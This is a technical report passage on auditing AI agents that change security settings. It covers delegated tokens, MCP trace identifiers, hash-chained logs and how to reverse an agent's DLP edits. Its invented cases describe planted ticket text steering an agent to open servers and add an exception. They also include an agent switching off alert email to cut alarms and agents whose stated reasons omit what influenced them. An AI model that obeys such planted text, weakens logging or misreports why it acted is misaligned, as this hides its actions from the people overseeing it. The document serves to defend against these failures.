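An agent with its own account can keep running, so the company has to give it a new owner. Suppose Bob takes over in July. If someone replaces Alice's name with Bob's in the register, Bob will appear to have owned the agent in June. The register should therefore record when each person owned the agent. Here it would show that nobody owned the agent in June, and the company would have to decide whether Alice's manager or the identity team should have noticed.

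### One agent instructs another

A help-desk agent reads Alice's request and asks a policy agent to make the change. Token exchange can record this by nesting one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "policy-agent-07",
    "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent-02" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the policy agent making the call, and the inner actor is the help-desk agent that had the authority before it. Jones and colleagues specify that a product must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims when it decides whether to allow a call. Earlier actors are "informational only", so a product can't use the nested claim to refuse changes that began with the help-desk agent. A company that wants such a rule would have to apply it earlier, when the policy agent asks the authorization server for the new token.

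The chain also records only token exchanges. If the help-desk agent sends the policy agent an ordinary message and the policy agent uses its own credential, the log will show only the policy agent. Even a complete chain doesn't include what the help-desk agent asked for, so it can't show which agent misunderstood Alice.

CrowdStrike (2026) claims that its identity product for agents preserves information about an agent's owner, its caller and the caller's device when one agent delegates to another. The announcement includes no test of this. A buyer could set up a chain of three agents and check whether the final log entry identifies all three.

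### Several people share a service account

Suppose five administrators each have three agent sessions open on an MCP server that runs under one service account. When a DLP rule changes, the product's log shows only the service account, which leaves 15 possible sessions and five possible people. The time of the change may narrow the list, but agents working at the same time can make many calls within a minute.

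The MCP server may be able to show which administrator was behind a change if it requires each one to sign in and records who sent each call. It could also exchange the administrator's token for a delegated one, so the product's own log would name them. If the server accepts calls without identifying the caller, nobody can reliably work out later who sent them. The administrators could compare their session histories, but these are on their own computers, and the person who made the mistake may have deleted theirs.

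### Planted text causes the change

Suppose Alice asks an agent to investigate a help-desk ticket. The ticket contains planted instructions for AI systems to open the finance servers to contractors, and the agent follows them. A delegated token would correctly show that the agent was acting for Alice, and every identifier in the log could be accurate. But the log would look the same if Alice had asked for the change.

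The question about the instruction now has two answers. Alice's request started the session, and the planted text apparently led to the change. To distinguish them, an investigator needs the text of the session, including what the agent read. Even then, finding a suspicious sentence doesn't prove that it caused the change, because the agent might have opened the servers anyway to try to resolve the ticket.

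An investigator can test this by repeating the session in a test environment, with and without the planted text. The runs have to use the same model version, and there have to be several of them because the same request can produce different results. If the agent opens the servers in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text is very probably the cause. If it does so about equally often in both sets, the fault more likely lies with the request or the model. (These numbers are invented.)

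The investigator must also use the ticketing system's records to find out who wrote the text. An outsider may have written it, but a dishonest administrator could also plant such text to get an agent to open the servers, then blame an attacker. The account that submitted the ticket is a starting point, though an agent may have been using that account too.

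## Audit trails: reconstructing and undoing what an agent did

An audit trail is the set of records people can use to reconstruct a change and its circumstances. When an agent changes a security setting, the AI application, a gateway, the MCP server and the security product may each keep part of that trail. Investigators usually have to combine these records because none covers the whole sequence from the user's request to the new setting.

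### Four layers of record

The AI application's transcript contains the user's request, the material the agent read, its tool calls and the results. It is normally the only record of what the user asked for. But it leaves out anything the user changes in the product's console. If the application stores the transcript on the user's computer, the user or an agent with file access may also be able to alter it.

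A gateway log shows the calls that passed through the gateway and the calls it blocked, which never reached the MCP server or the product. Logs vary a lot in detail. Cloudflare lets administrators search up to 30 days of web traffic by host, path, user and action. That search couldn't distinguish listing NetBird's access policies from deleting one, because clients call all of NetBird's tools at the same address, ending in `/api/mcp`. Cloudflare can also scan the body of a request for patterns, but only the first 1,024 bytes. A gateway built for MCP can record more. *MCP Gateway audit logs*, from the integration software company Boomi, lists the tool name, target server and arguments of each call.

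The MCP server receives the tool call and then sends a request to the product's API, so its log can link the call to the change it caused if the developer builds it to do so. MCP has its own logging feature, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks it for removal and points developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, or to a local server's error output. Developers also have to check the tool result to log the outcome correctly, because an MCP server can report a failed tool call in an otherwise ordinary response. A log that keeps only the web status code may show that failure as a success.

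The product's administrator log records changes made by any route, including the console, scripts and agents. NetBird's *Audit Events Logging* describes a log that is on by default and tracks changes to access policies, groups, setup keys and system settings. Each event includes the time, the activity, the user who triggered it and the target, according to a copy of NetBird's API documentation. Such a log can't show why anyone wanted a change, and it often lists an agent's changes under its user's name.

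### Joining the records

An investigator can try to match the four logs by time, but clocks differ and several agents may be making calls within the same second. A shared identifier is much more reliable. The usual choice is a trace identifier, a long random value that each system copies into its own records. The MCP specification gives this example of the field that holds it, called `traceparent`:

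```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The long value in the middle is the trace identifier, which stays the same across systems. The shorter value after it identifies the step that made the call. The first digits give the format's version, and the last digits show whether the caller is recording the trace.

For a change to a security setting, the process would go like this:

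1. The AI application creates a trace identifier for the agent's tool call.
2. The MCP client puts it in `_meta`, the part of the request reserved for such information.
3. The gateway and the MCP server copy it into their logs.
4. The server passes it to the product's API. If the product doesn't record it, the server stores the product's own change number beside the trace identifier.

Many products will need the workaround in the last step, because a trace that stops just before the setting is of little use in explaining it.

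MCP's support for traces is recent and optional. The July 2026 revision reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, but a client can leave them all out (Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026)). Some software, such as the C# development kit, already worked this way, according to the proposal behind the change, which Model Context Protocol has accepted as final. The proposal also explains that differing names would break the links between logs. According to Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate (2026), a trace can now follow a tool call from the AI application through the server to whatever the server calls next.

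That works only if every program in the chain takes part. The four main MCP development kits supported the new revision on its release day, but servers built with them don't necessarily record traces. The Ruby kit, for example, passes the trace fields through unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, says version 2 of the `mcp` package passes the trace on automatically. Langfuse, a monitoring product, warns that clients and servers produce separate traces by default. A company can test its own chain by having an agent make one harmless change and searching each log for the same identifier.

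OpenTelemetry also defines standard names for the fields in these records, and they are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* explains that its MCP fields have moved to a separate collection for generative AI. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* notes that this collection is still marked "Development" and has no numbered releases, so it advises companies to pin the version they use. The July revision removed the protocol's session identifier, so the collection's `mcp.session.id` field may be blank for newer clients unless the company fills it with its own identifier.

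Several values in an MCP request look like substitutes for a trace identifier but aren't:

- The request number has to be unique only among calls still waiting for a reply, so a client can use the number 7 many times in a day.
- One connection may carry calls from unrelated sessions.
- The client's name is whatever the client reports, and the specification warns against relying on it for security decisions.

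A lost reply can also cause an agent to make the same change twice. If the connection breaks before the client gets an answer, the client must send the call again under a new request number, but the server may already have carried out the original call. An agent that meant to create one DLP rule may therefore have created two. A server could prevent this by recognising repeated operations, but investigators should still check for duplicates.

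Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but an audit trail must include every change. Companies should exempt calls that change settings from sampling, or write audit records separately and use the trace only to link them.

### What each record should contain

A useful record of a change includes at least the time, the person, the agent, the session, the tool, its parameters, the old and new values, the approval and the outcome. Two well-known standards require some of these fields.

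Control AU-3 in NIST's SP 800-53 requires each audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects involved. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1 requires logs to capture "all actions taken by any individual with administrative access", including interactive use of application or system accounts. Each entry must include the user, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the origin, and the name of the affected data, component or service.

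The table compares these requirements with the event that Cloudflare's WriteGuard sends to its central log, as Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe it.

| Field | WriteGuard event | AU-3 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Duration listed; a timestamp is likely but not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Person | User | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Client | Arguably, as a "subject" | Not separately |
| Session | Not in the list of fields | No | No |
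| Tool | Server, tool and risk tier | As the type of event | As the type of event |
| Parameters | Apparently some, without secret values | No | No |
| Old and new values | Not listed | No | No |
| Approval | Not listed | No | No |
| Outcome | Successful, failed or blocked | Yes | Yes |

WriteGuard's event is good for finding out which tools agents use and how often calls fail. But going by the published description, it doesn't include the old value of a setting, so it wouldn't be enough to undo a change. The two standards don't require the old value either. An entry showing that Alice successfully updated a named DLP rule from the admin console at 09:05 would satisfy both lists without showing what the rule did before the change.

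PCI DSS is also awkward to apply to an agent that runs unattended under a system account, since the rule refers to individuals and interactive use. A cautious company would log the agent's changes anyway, because otherwise it would have better records of what a human administrator did than of what the agent did, even though the agent can change the same settings much faster.

A record should keep the person and the agent in separate fields, and investigators need to know which field identifies which. *Investigate agent activity*, from the identity vendor SecureAuth, tells customers that the actor in its tool-call events is always the agent. It says an alert based on that field "will blame Claude Code rather than the person whose access it used". In other products, such as the ticketing system in Cloudflare's story about Joe, the person is wrongly blamed for what the agent did.

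Some logs save space by recording only differences. When someone changes an identity's access in Lunar.dev's gateway, the log lists the servers added or removed but not the full set of permissions. To find out what an agent could reach last Tuesday, an investigator has to start from a known set of permissions and apply each change up to that day in order. One missing event can make every later answer wrong, so it would be worth also saving a complete copy of the permissions each night.

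### Three agent changes and one human edit

In an invented case, Alice, an administrator, asks an agent to "cut the false alarms from the customer-records rule". Her DLP product, unlike Google's Chrome server, lets agents edit rules. The agent narrows the rule to match only files with at least ten customer records, adds an exception for a file-sharing site and switches off the alert email. While the agent is working, Alice opens the console and extends the rule to the finance department.

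The agent uses Alice's credential, so the product logs all four changes under her name:

| Change | Time | Account | Setting | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-901 | 09:03:05 | alice | Minimum records in a file | 1 | 10 |
| c-902 | 09:04:20 | alice | Departments | Sales, Support | Sales, Support, Finance |
| c-903 | 09:05:02 | alice | Exceptions | None | `files.example.net` |
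| c-904 | 09:05:40 | alice | Alert email | On | Off |

The other layers contain records like these, with the trace identifier shortened:

```json
{"layer": "transcript", "time": "09:02:10", "session": "s-41",
 "request": "Cut the false alarms from the customer-records rule"}

{"layer": "transcript", "time": "09:04:48", "session": "s-41",
 "read": "ticket 881", "text": "Please exclude files.example.net"}

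{"layer": "gateway", "time": "09:05:02", "trace": "0af7",
 "user": "alice", "tool": "update_rule", "decision": "allowed"}

{"layer": "server", "time": "09:05:02", "trace": "0af7",
 "session": "s-41", "tool": "update_rule",
 "arguments": {"addException": "files.example.net"},
 "change": "c-903"}
```

Suppose a colleague notices the exception at 10:00 and wants to know where it came from. She can work backwards:

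1. The product's log shows that change c-903 added the exception. It names only Alice's account.
2. The MCP server's log links c-903 to session s-41 and trace 0af7.
3. A search of the server's log for s-41 also finds c-901 and c-904, but not c-902.
4. The gateway log has a matching call for each of the three changes, and it shows no blocked attempts.
5. The transcript of s-41 contains Alice's request and the ticket that the agent read 14 seconds before adding the exception.

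The agent therefore made three of the changes. Raising the minimum was a plausible response to the request, though it lets smaller leaks through. Switching off the alert email reduced the alarms in Alice's inbox without making the rule more accurate. The exception closely matches a sentence in the ticket, which an outsider may have written.

c-902 isn't in the MCP server's log, so Alice probably made it herself. But an agent that called the product's API directly with her token would also have left no entry there. The colleague can ask Alice, or check the browser or network address behind the change if the product records it.

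Without the transcript, the colleague can still identify the three changes, the session and the old values, and she can still undo everything. But she can't tell whether Alice asked for the exception. If Alice had typed "and exclude files.example.net", the product, gateway and server would have produced the same records. This matters because if the idea came from Alice, someone should talk to her about the rule. If it came from the ticket, the company needs to find out who wrote the ticket and whether other agents have read it.

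### Undoing the agent's changes

The colleague should first stop session s-41, in the AI application or at the gateway, so that the agent doesn't make further changes while she works. She should then revoke the agent's token, because another program may have copied it and stopping the session doesn't invalidate it. If all Alice's agents share the token, revoking it will also interrupt Alice's other sessions, which is acceptable during an incident. The colleague may need to separately revoke tokens that the agent obtained by exchange, and any accounts or keys it created.

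She then lists every setting the session changed and compares its value before the agent's change, the value the agent set and the live value. If the live value is still the agent's, she can restore the old one. If it's different, somebody has changed the setting since, and a person should decide what it ought to be.

| Setting | Before the agent | Set by the agent | Live at 10:00 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
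| Minimum records in a file | 1 | 10 | 10 | Restore 1 |
| Exceptions | None | `files.example.net` | `files.example.net` | Remove that site |
| Alert email | On | Off | Off | Switch it on |
| Departments | Sales, Support | Not changed | Sales, Support, Finance | Leave it alone |

If another administrator had added a second site to the exceptions at 09:30, the live list would no longer match the value the agent set. The colleague should then remove only `files.example.net`, not empty the list. If an agent has changed the same setting several times, she should reverse the latest change first.

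Restoring the whole rule as it stood at 09:00 would be quicker, but it would silently remove the finance department. This mistake is easy to make with tools that save a complete object. NetBird says its tools for making changes "create, replace or delete" objects, so anyone using one for a repair should start from the live policy, correct only the affected fields and send the corrected policy back.

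Even a careful reversal can change the effect of Alice's edit. She may have added the finance department because the narrower rule seemed unlikely to send a busy team too many warnings. With the minimum back at one record, finance staff could get far more warnings than she expected, so the colleague should tell her before making the change or soon after.

Changing settings can't undo all of the damage. For 55 minutes, employees could upload customer records to the file-sharing site without triggering the rule. The DLP log won't list those uploads, because it records only rule matches. A network log that records the host and user may show who visited the site, and the company can then ask those people what they sent.

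Restoring a full backup is usually a poor way to undo an agent's changes. Suppose administrators and agents have made 40 changes since last night's backup of the company's whole security configuration, and that agent made three of them. Restoring the backup would also reverse the other 37. One of these may have removed the access of an employee who left that morning, and another may have closed a hole that an attacker was using. If the backup includes the product's log, restoring it could also erase the evidence of what the agent did.

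Backups are still useful when the log is incomplete or the agent has changed thousands of settings. An administrator can load the backup into a test environment and compare it with the live configuration. The comparison shows what changed, though not who changed it, and people can then choose which settings to restore.

### Delay, secrets and private content

Roe-Meschke and Johnson say WriteGuard sends its events asynchronously so that the agent gets its answer without waiting for the log. But if the logging program crashes or loses its connection after the change and before delivery, the event may disappear. Cloudflare hasn't decided how strong a delivery guarantee to offer, and it plans to use the beta to learn what customers require.

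Small losses add up over a long session. If a system loses each event with probability *p*, and losses are independent, the chance that the log of *n* calls is complete is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of going unrecorded, the log of a 200-call session has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of being complete. Nearly one session in five would be missing at least one event. In practice, losses tend to cluster during failures, so most logs would be complete and a few would have large gaps, probably at the moments investigators care about most.

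A safer method is to save a record of the intended change before making it and add the outcome afterwards. If the program crashes in between, the unfinished record shows that someone needs to check the setting. Saving the record first adds a short delay to every change, and the company has to decide whether to allow changes while the log is unavailable. For security settings the delay seems well worth it, because an administrator will rarely notice a few extra milliseconds when saving a rule. Asynchronous logging suits the much larger number of calls that only read data better.

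WriteGuard omits from its log the values of parameters that Cloudflare considers secret or sensitive. This protects passwords and keys if someone steals the log, but it can also hide what an agent changed. If a company treats DLP patterns as sensitive, for example, the record of an edit may show only that one hidden pattern replaced another.

One solution is to log a keyed fingerprint of each hidden value, which software calculates from the value and a secret key. Investigators can then see whether two values are the same and check a suspected value against the record. A fingerprint made without a key would be weaker for short values such as card numbers or PINs, because an attacker could try every possibility until one matched. The company still needs the old value to undo the change, and should keep it in the product's version history or another store with tighter access.

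Full transcripts help investigators the most, but they also expose the most private content. A session about false alarms may include customer records from flagged files, an employee's complaint to the help desk and anything else the agent read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording search queries and retrieved documents optional, and warns that query text may be sensitive. Rubinlake recommends clear rules on whether to store the full content, a fingerprint of it or only a reference to content stored elsewhere.

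It's sensible to keep the structured records longer than the transcripts. PCI DSS requires at least 12 months of audit history, with the most recent three months immediately available, so Cloudflare's 30-day search window would not be enough by itself for a business that must meet that standard. Transcripts could be deleted sooner, except those from sessions that changed an access policy or are under investigation.

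Transcripts and logs also preserve any instructions an attacker planted, so another agent asked to investigate will read the same instructions. That agent should have read-only access, and a person should make the repairs.

### Hash-chained records

Someone who can edit a log can hide a change or blame another person for it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each record's fingerprint from the record and the fingerprint before it. If *H* is a cryptographic hash function, *rᵢ* is the *i*th record, *h₀* is a fixed starting value and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

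*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

The MCP server's log in Alice's case has three records. The short fingerprints below are invented, since real ones are much longer.

| Record | Fingerprint formula | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after someone edits *r₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r₁*: minimum raised to 10 | *H*(*h₀* ‖ *r₁*) | 5e1c | 5e1c |
| *r₂*: exception added for `files.example.net` | *H*(*h₁* ‖ *r₂*) | a97f | 6b20 |
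| *r₃*: alert email switched off | *H*(*h₂* ‖ *r₃*) | 03d8 | c4e1 |

If someone changes the site in *r₂* to a harmless one, the record's recalculated fingerprint is 6b20, which doesn't match the stored a97f. Replacing a97f with 6b20 doesn't hide the change, because *r₃*'s fingerprint depends on *r₂*'s and would now be wrong, so the person would have to replace that one too.

But anyone with full control of the log can do this, and the altered chain will be consistent. They could also delete *r₃*, and the two remaining records would still form a valid chain. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, 03d8, where people who can edit the log can't reach it. AWS offers something similar for CloudTrail. Each hour it can produce a signed file that contains the fingerprints of recent log files and refers to the previous signed file.

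Anyone with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can use the chain to prove that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the software calculated that fingerprint. The records may still have been wrong from the start, for example if the MCP server logged the wrong session. The chain also can't reveal a change that never reached the log, such as one that an agent made with a script.

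A chain also doesn't meet NIST's control AU-10, on non-repudiation, which requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed the actions an organisation chooses to cover. The chain shows that the entry naming Alice hasn't changed, but not that Alice or a particular agent performed the action. Digital signatures are better evidence of who acted, as long as Alice and the agent have separate keys. If the agent can use Alice's key, its signature will look like hers.

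### Keeping the logging settings out of reach

An agent's credential shouldn't let it turn off logging, shorten the time a company keeps records or change where they go. An agent trying to reduce alarms could disable the logging that produces them without meaning to hide its work, and an attacker who had taken over the agent would have a stronger motive to disable it. In either case, the company would lose the records it needed to review the agent's changes.

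The risk already exists in products such as Google's Chrome server, which has a tool for turning off Security Insights. An investigator may need Security Insights reports to find out what employees uploaded while a DLP rule was faulty, although these reports are separate from the administrator log. A gateway could withhold the tool from agents that don't need it.

PCI DSS requires companies to log when anyone starts, stops or pauses audit logging, and to protect the log files from modification. The record of a stoppage should go to a separate system with its own credentials, because an agent that has gained control of the original log could delete any record kept there. This is particularly important for MCP servers that run on an administrator's computer, where a coding agent may have permission to edit both the transcript and the server's log.

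### Finding the faulty step

Records are useful only if someone can work out from them what went wrong. Two studies in 2025 found that the language models of the time did this badly. Companies will still be tempted to use language models for it, because a session may contain hundreds of steps.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step the decisive mistake occurred. The researchers then asked language models to find both. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best accuracy for the exact step was only 14.2%. The second result matters more in Alice's case, because her colleague already knows which agent acted and needs to find the point where it went beyond the request.

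*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill on 148 agent traces in which people had marked each error's type and location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 11%. Both studies used older models and general tasks such as answering questions and writing code, so current models may do much better on a short log of policy changes. The results are still a good reason to have a person check an AI-written incident report against the records, especially its account of which step caused the problem.

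*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's activity at the operating-system level. It captures the agent's encrypted exchanges with its language model and links them to the commands and file operations that follow, without changing the agent's code. The researchers report that this slowed the system by less than 3%. Such a tool could show that an agent had run a script to call a product's API directly, which neither an MCP gateway nor the MCP server would record. However, it works only on computers that the company controls, and it collects the same private content as a transcript.

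### An agent's stated reason

Some products prompt the agent to explain each call. MCPProxy, for example, is a program that sits between agents and MCP servers. A sample record in its *Activity Log* documentation shows the agent's declared intent alongside the call's arguments, response and session identifier. The declared intent includes the type of operation, the sensitivity of the data and a reason, which in the sample is creating a bug report.

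A stated reason can help an investigator. If the agent in Alice's case wrote "excluding the site requested in ticket 881", her colleague would know where to look. If it wrote "read-only check" beside a call that changed a rule, the contradiction would be worth investigating. But the same model that chose the action also wrote the reason, so the reason is good evidence of how the agent accounted for the change but weaker evidence of what caused it.

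*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models mention in their written reasoning what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, then selected the cases in which the hint had evidently changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

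These percentages come from test questions and models that are now old, so they shouldn't be applied to an agent that edits DLP rules in late 2026. Such an agent could still make the same omission. It might record "reducing false alarms as requested" when the sentence in the ticket led it to choose that particular site. That explanation would be consistent with Alice's request and would give her colleague no reason to open the ticket. Testing it would require rerunning the session with and without that sentence.
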